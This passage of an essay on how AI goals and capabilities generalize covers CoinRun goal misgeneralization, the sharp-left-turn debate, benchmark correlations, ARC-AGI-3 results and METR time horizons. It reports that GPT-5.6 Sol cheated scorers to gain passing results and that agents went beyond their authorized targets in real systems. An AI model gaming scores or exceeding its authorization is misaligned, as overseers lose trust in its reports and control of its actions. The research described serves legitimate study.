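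The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without picking up the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The maze agent that goes to red objects instead of doors was an imagined example of the same failure.

During training, touching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned, as with the robot vacuum that could follow either walls or white surfaces. The failure became much less common when the researchers placed the coin randomly in even a small percentage of the training levels. In those levels, an agent that always ran to the end could miss its reward.

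This solution takes little effort for someone who already knows which two goals the training levels fail to separate, but it is much less useful if nobody has noticed that the goals coincide in those levels.

In another of their tests, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting them even after it had more than it could use.

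Neither experiment establishes what the agent's goal is. The CoinRun behavior fits "reach the end wall", "keep moving right", and many stranger goals, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But the agent reliably reaches the end of these levels, so it is an optimizer by behavior for that outcome and a poor one for collecting coins.

### Do capabilities generalize further than goals?

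In CoinRun, the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that something similar, which he called the "sharp left turn", could happen to advanced AI on a much larger scale. He expects that an AI system's capabilities may at some point carry over to many new areas, while whatever had kept its goals acceptable does not.

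One argument for this view is that failed predictions give a system reason to correct its false beliefs but not its unintended goals. If an engineer has a false belief about steel, her bridge may sag whatever she wants it for, and she can then correct the belief. But a CoinRun agent that heads for the end wall can predict every jump perfectly and reach the wall every time, and nothing in the level will send it back for the coin. We should therefore expect capable systems to converge on similar beliefs about the world, but we have no equal reason to expect them to converge on the goals we intended.

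Soares also compares AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and it produced brains that could eventually build rockets. Yet people now use contraception, which reduces the number of descendants they leave.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks this comparison is misleading. Genes mostly determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person then learns how to behave during their own life. People today did their learning in the modern world, so they are not like a trained network in an unfamiliar environment. Evolution also gave people built-in rewards for things that usually led to children, such as sex, rather than directly for the number of their descendants.

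Pope's second objection is that AI developers can inspect a system and correct it as often as they choose, whereas evolution can't intervene when someone learns the wrong thing. A human brain goes through roughly billions of learning steps for each step of evolution.

Pope also explains the sudden growth of human abilities differently. For most of our history, he argues, each generation lost most of what the previous one had learned, and abilities grew quickly once people could pass on much more of it. He sees no similar waste in AI training that a small change could suddenly put to use.

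These objections seriously weaken the comparison with evolution, but the argument from feedback doesn't depend on that comparison. Pope's point about supervision is the most relevant, because developers can provide the correction that the world doesn't. Putting the coin in unexpected places is a small example. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers will notice an unintended goal while they can still correct it. CoinRun can't settle that, because its designers knew from the start what to look for.

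KataGo is a problem for the other half of the argument, because it shows that capabilities can also fail to generalize and that the failure may go unnoticed for a long time. A wrong prediction is corrected only if it is tested. KataGo's misjudgment of rings survived more than 15,000 GPU-days of training because its usual opponent made the same mistake. Even after people trained it against the attack that exploited this mistake, new versions of the attack still worked.

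One reply to Pope is that many different rules fit any complicated set of training data and most of them go wrong on other data, so we should expect a network to learn a wrong goal unless its inductive bias happens to favor the intended one. But this argument applies just as much to capabilities, since most rules that fit a set of Go games also lead to terrible moves in new positions. Anyone who uses it to predict wrong goals has to explain why inductive bias would produce the intended capabilities but not the intended goals. The argument from feedback is an attempt to explain this, but then the conclusion depends on the feedback rather than on the number of rules that fit the data.

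### Extrapolating human values

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by teaching a system what people value. Ideally, Garriga-Alonso writes, an algorithm would learn from examples of human values, extend them correctly to every new case, and ask for more examples whenever it isn't sure. He argues that no algorithm can guarantee this without assumptions about what human values are like.

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies here too, with people's judgments as the labels. A system that can ask for help still needs assumptions, because it has to decide which new cases are similar enough to old ones to handle without asking.

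The problem differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's, because here people state their judgments directly, but only for some cases.

Garriga-Alonso points out that the same reasoning applies to recognizing objects in photographs, which computers do well. The reasoning therefore can't show that a system will fail to learn human values. It only shows that success depends on assumptions about how new cases relate to old ones, and those assumptions may be true.

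For the same reason, the no-free-lunch theorems support neither Soares nor Pope. If every possible world is equally likely, a system's predictions about unseen cases and its judgments about what people would want are both no better than chance, so neither generalizes further than the other. Feedback wouldn't help either, because a bridge that sags today would provide no information about the bridge someone builds tomorrow.

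The argument from feedback assumes that past mistakes are a guide to future ones. If they are, capabilities might generalize further than goals, because the same physical laws apply everywhere, while human values are complicated and differ from case to case. But goals might also generalize well if the training data contain many human judgments and developers keep correcting the system. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about the training data, the system's inductive bias, and how closely people supervise it.

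## How general-purpose models perform across unfamiliar tasks

Learned optimizers, Sokoban agents and Go programs each do one kind of task. A general-purpose language model can draft a contract, fix a program and play a game with the same weights, so its results are more direct evidence of how broad one trained system's abilities can be.

### One ranking across many tests

Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that each produce a score. If training gave models only separate skills, a model's rank on one benchmark would be a poor guide to its rank on another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For example, if the third of five models moves to first place on a second benchmark and the others stay in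 the same order, the correlation is 0.7.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another nearly as well across categories as within them.

Epoch combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark has a curve that converts the index into an expected score:

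$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose index equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model ten points higher should score 73%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these predictions match actual scores very well. If abilities were unrelated, one number per model would predict its scores badly.

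Epoch used principal component analysis to look for differences between models that the single number doesn't capture. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. Epoch calls the second one "Claudiness" because it reflects the typical profile of Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong at tasks that take many actions and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

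If all possible tasks are weighted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, one model's lead over another on past tasks doesn't help predict which will lead on the next. The correlations between benchmark scores are therefore further evidence that the tasks people test share regularities. But they make current models look more general than they are. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models from a long period than across current models alone.

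The number of components an analysis finds also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* compares two analyses from 2023, one of which found three underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and the other one. It argues that such results mean little unless the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, and that its intervals depend on modeling assumptions, as with IQ. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale need not be the same improvement as one lower down.

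In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A group of models could have perfectly correlated scores on every benchmark and still fail at everything the benchmarks leave out.

The correlations also do not establish that learning one skill helps with another. If a company trains each new model on more mathematics problems and more legal documents, scores in both subjects will rise, even if training in one does not help with the other.

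### Whether training in one field helps in others

Since late 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from training them to reason before they answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check a sum or run a test. A program can't easily check legal advice or a short story, so developers would benefit a great deal if training on mathematics also made models better at writing those.

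Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made comparable gains in other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained one model on mathematics alone by two methods. When it was trained with reinforcement learning, its gains carried over well to other fields, but when it was trained to imitate worked solutions, it often lost general abilities.

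How much a model gains from training in other fields also depends on the field being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with reinforcement learning in six fields. Training in other fields easily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved meaningfully only after training in the same field. The researchers relate this difference to the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, which contains far more mathematics, code and science.

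This second result supports a weaker form of step 4 of the argument, which says that systems optimize only in environments like those they were trained in. Reinforcement learning seems to help a model use knowledge it already has, and to help less when the model has little. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded to measure progress toward AGI, made a stronger claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and have an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. Results on the foundation's own benchmark soon tested that claim.

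### Games without instructions

Experiments such as arithmetic in base 9 change one rule of a familiar task. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 benchmark, the player has to discover all the rules. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, and the player can use up to five keys, click a cell, or undo a move. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do, or how to win.

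In one public game, small patterned tiles show which neighboring tiles must match a reference color and which must differ. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses this game to illustrate the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks, because a player can learn what the patterns mean only by experimenting. A good player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

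The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", and assumed only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. Their test for this resembles Kolmogorov complexity. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

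The designers also reject any level that random moves solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they allow occasional lucky solutions on the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the model takes, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Testers stop a run at about five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, because only actions inside the game count.

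Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then fails gets 40%. A model can earn a small bonus by beating the baseline on a level, but the bonus can't make up for levels it didn't complete.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. But OpenAI estimates from the play records that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

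### From less than 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a game with five levels, completing only the tutorial level at human efficiency is worth 6.7%, so the model was failing or wasting moves even on tutorial levels. Two slightly newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

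ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

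With the better software, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

Despite this efficiency, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

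Astra's notes contain a compact model of each game, written in a shorthand it invented for that game. They record where objects were, which control moved which part, and what sequence of changes to make next. Richens and colleagues' theorem on world models couldn't distinguish an agent that plans from a huge table of stored responses. Astra couldn't have had such a table for games it had never seen, so the notes make planning a much more natural explanation, though they don't show exactly how the network produces them.

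These results are hard to reconcile with the foundation's claim in March that reasoning models depend on knowledge of a field. At least in small games with fixed rules, models can now learn what they need as they play.

### Where the ability lies

A model's *harness* is the software around it, which controls what information the model receives and retains, which tools it can use, and when it is prompted for a move. Astra's two scores come from running the same weights in different harnesses.

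In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense the history when it gets too long, instead of dropping the oldest part.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reporting that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is only about 42 frames at one character for each of a frame's 4,096 cells. With both features turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth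 as much text.

A harness that deletes part of the record changes the system's policy. Nayebi's example of two identical hallways applies here, because skill cannot help an agent that has forgotten which one it entered.

In the Standard harness, Astra scores between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasons before each move. In the adapter, it scores at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting probably comes from how the adapter handles long histories.

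But the harness contains no rules or strategies for these games. Sol, with similar features, scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones in Astra's official test. Astra did better on the harder games without those features. The ability to work out an unfamiliar game therefore comes mostly from the model, while the harness determines how much of what the model has worked out it can still use a hundred moves later.

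A harness can also contain the solution. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that hand-built harnesses don't carry their success over to unseen games. However, neither of these games was among the three targets, so the example shows that a strategy can carry over to one new game but not another.

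The ARC Prize Foundation at first refused to use special harnesses for official scores, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need such outside help. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI published its results, the foundation replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Critics questioned whether the setup was fair to OpenAI, since OpenAI's interface might have lacked features that Anthropic's already offered. The foundation now reports scores from both kinds of setup.

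OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher scores, but its explanation also matters for step 4. The company trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in view, so a harness that removes that reasoning is unfamiliar to them in any game. Much of the models' apparent failure on new games came from having to remember in a new way, much as VeLO failed on networks that someone else had already partly trained. A list of the tasks a system was trained on would not reveal either problem.

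A third setup gave Astra a place to write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would move, then checked the predictions against the patrols' actual movements. Astra and its programs together were clearly an optimizer by mechanism, because the route-finding program compared possible routes. That search ran outside the network and didn't exist until Astra wrote it, so a network may not need a built-in search for a particular environment if it can write one while working there.

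### How unfamiliar the games were

The foundation gave the public only 25 games to practice on. It kept another 110 private, half for testing models and half for a competition, and designed them to be harder than the public ones and to use mostly different mechanics.

The foundation took these precautions because of problems with its older benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The foundation believes that frontier models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colors that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful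 reasoning, until any new puzzle is close to one the model has practiced.

Models that do equally well on those puzzles can differ enormously on the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

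ARC Prize lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, and GPT-6's is the one from the Provider Adapter, so different harnesses may explain part of these gaps. Even so, a high score on the older puzzles is a poor guide to performance on the games. Nobody could have predicted such different results from the first two columns alone.

Developers could prepare for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, by training on thousands of invented games. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to exclude specially prepared models, but it can't inspect every company's training data. A model that learned from many games how to work out a new one would still have generalized, as the small models of Raventós and colleagues did after enough practice tasks. But its ability might cover only similar games. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed goals and rules that never involve chance, unlike much of real life.

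In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a less favorable result from a test in which models repeatedly play the same complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. The test came before Astra, but it measures whether a model gets better at a game by replaying it, which a single pass through ARC-AGI-3 does not.

The grid format may also have made the early scores look worse than they should. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five new games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Humans no longer had an advantage in number of steps in these games, which suggests that spatial reasoning was a large part of the difficulty, although some of the puzzles are so spatial that the text versions could only approximate them. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't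 the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game once a harness supplied the right strategy. Both could be true if models can read the grid well enough to follow a strategy but not well enough to discover one.

### The length of task that a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compares fields by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It measures length by how long a task takes a human professional. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model that completes half of the tasks that take professionals two hours has a two-hour horizon, however quickly the model works.

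METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks, then extended the measure to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In preliminary figures for that comparison, the horizon was about an hour and a half for software and broadly similar for mathematics contests, science questions and understanding videos. For operating a computer through its screen, it was about 100 times shorter, or roughly a minute.

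A hundredfold gap in time horizon is between six and seven doublings. METR estimated that the horizon on software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, so at that rate the weaker field would be two to four years behind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting points, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

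This unevenness doesn't match what people find difficult. Many people who can find and rename a file couldn't answer any question in a mathematics contest. Knowing only that a task is easy for people is therefore little help in predicting whether a model can do it.

The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under two hours to more than 20. Even an accurate horizon wouldn't describe what a model can do in an ordinary job. METR compares its human baseline to a new hire or an outside contractor, whereas an experienced employee knows a great deal about the company that no task description includes.

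### When a model pursues the score

METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show another problem with measuring ability. In some runs, the model cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. The highest value is at least 23 times the lowest, even though the model and tasks were the same. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

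The lowest of the three values comes from giving cheating no credit, and it is the most relevant one for someone who wants the work done. But successful cheating can also take considerable skill, since the model has to find out how the scorer works and how to satisfy it. Like the boat that circled in the lagoon, the model may optimize the score well while doing poorly at the intended task. In 2026, agents also pursued test objectives in real computer systems outside the test. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterward, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

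This complicates testing step 4 with benchmark scores. Suppose a model scores 90% in familiar environments and 40% in new ones. It might be less capable in the new ones, or it might have cheated in the familiar ones and found no way to cheat in the new ones. If it scores 90% in both, it may have learned to find weaknesses in scorers. Researchers have to examine the runs to tell these cases apart.

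### Research without an answer key

Research projects avoid part of this problem because no program can check the result, but somebody then has to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to evaluate the agents' work. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

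This evidence is early, since it comes from two papers and a few runs, and the judges knew the questions better than almost anyone else would. It suggests that a benchmark of programming tasks would overestimate these agents' ability as researchers. A model trained mainly on tasks that a program can check gets much more practice at running experiments, where success depends on whether the code works, than at deciding which experiment would answer the question or whether the results support a conclusion, which have no such clear test.

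The agents' failure fits the foundation's second condition, an exact way to check answers, better than its first, because a language model's training data covers few subjects more thoroughly than machine learning. Familiar subject matter therefore doesn't guarantee success, and Astra solved games even though their rules were unfamiliar.

### Benchmarks and the average over all problems

As with the tests of learned optimizers, broad success on these benchmarks doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because people chose all the problems, and all of them come from one orderly world. ARC-AGI-3, for example, includes only games that at least two of ten testers could finish, which rules out almost every game whose moves have random effects.

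ARC-AGI-3 could hardly reveal the losses that the theorems require. Random play solves most of its levels at most once in 10,000 attempts, so a model that always fails such a level has a success rate at most 0.01 percentage points below that of random play, while a model that always solves it has a success rate almost 100 points above. It would therefore take about 10,000 failed levels to offset a single solved one. A model could do extremely well on every benchmark of this kind while its losses were spread across games that are too numerous and too pointless for anyone to build.

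Uneven success doesn't confirm the theorems either. They don't imply that using a computer screen should be harder than a mathematics contest, and people can do both. Scores on Epoch's benchmarks have mostly risen together, whereas if the theorems explained the gaps, better results in one field would require worse results in others. The gaps have more ordinary causes, such as sparse training data, a harness that discards useful information, or work that no program can check, and developers can change at least the first two.
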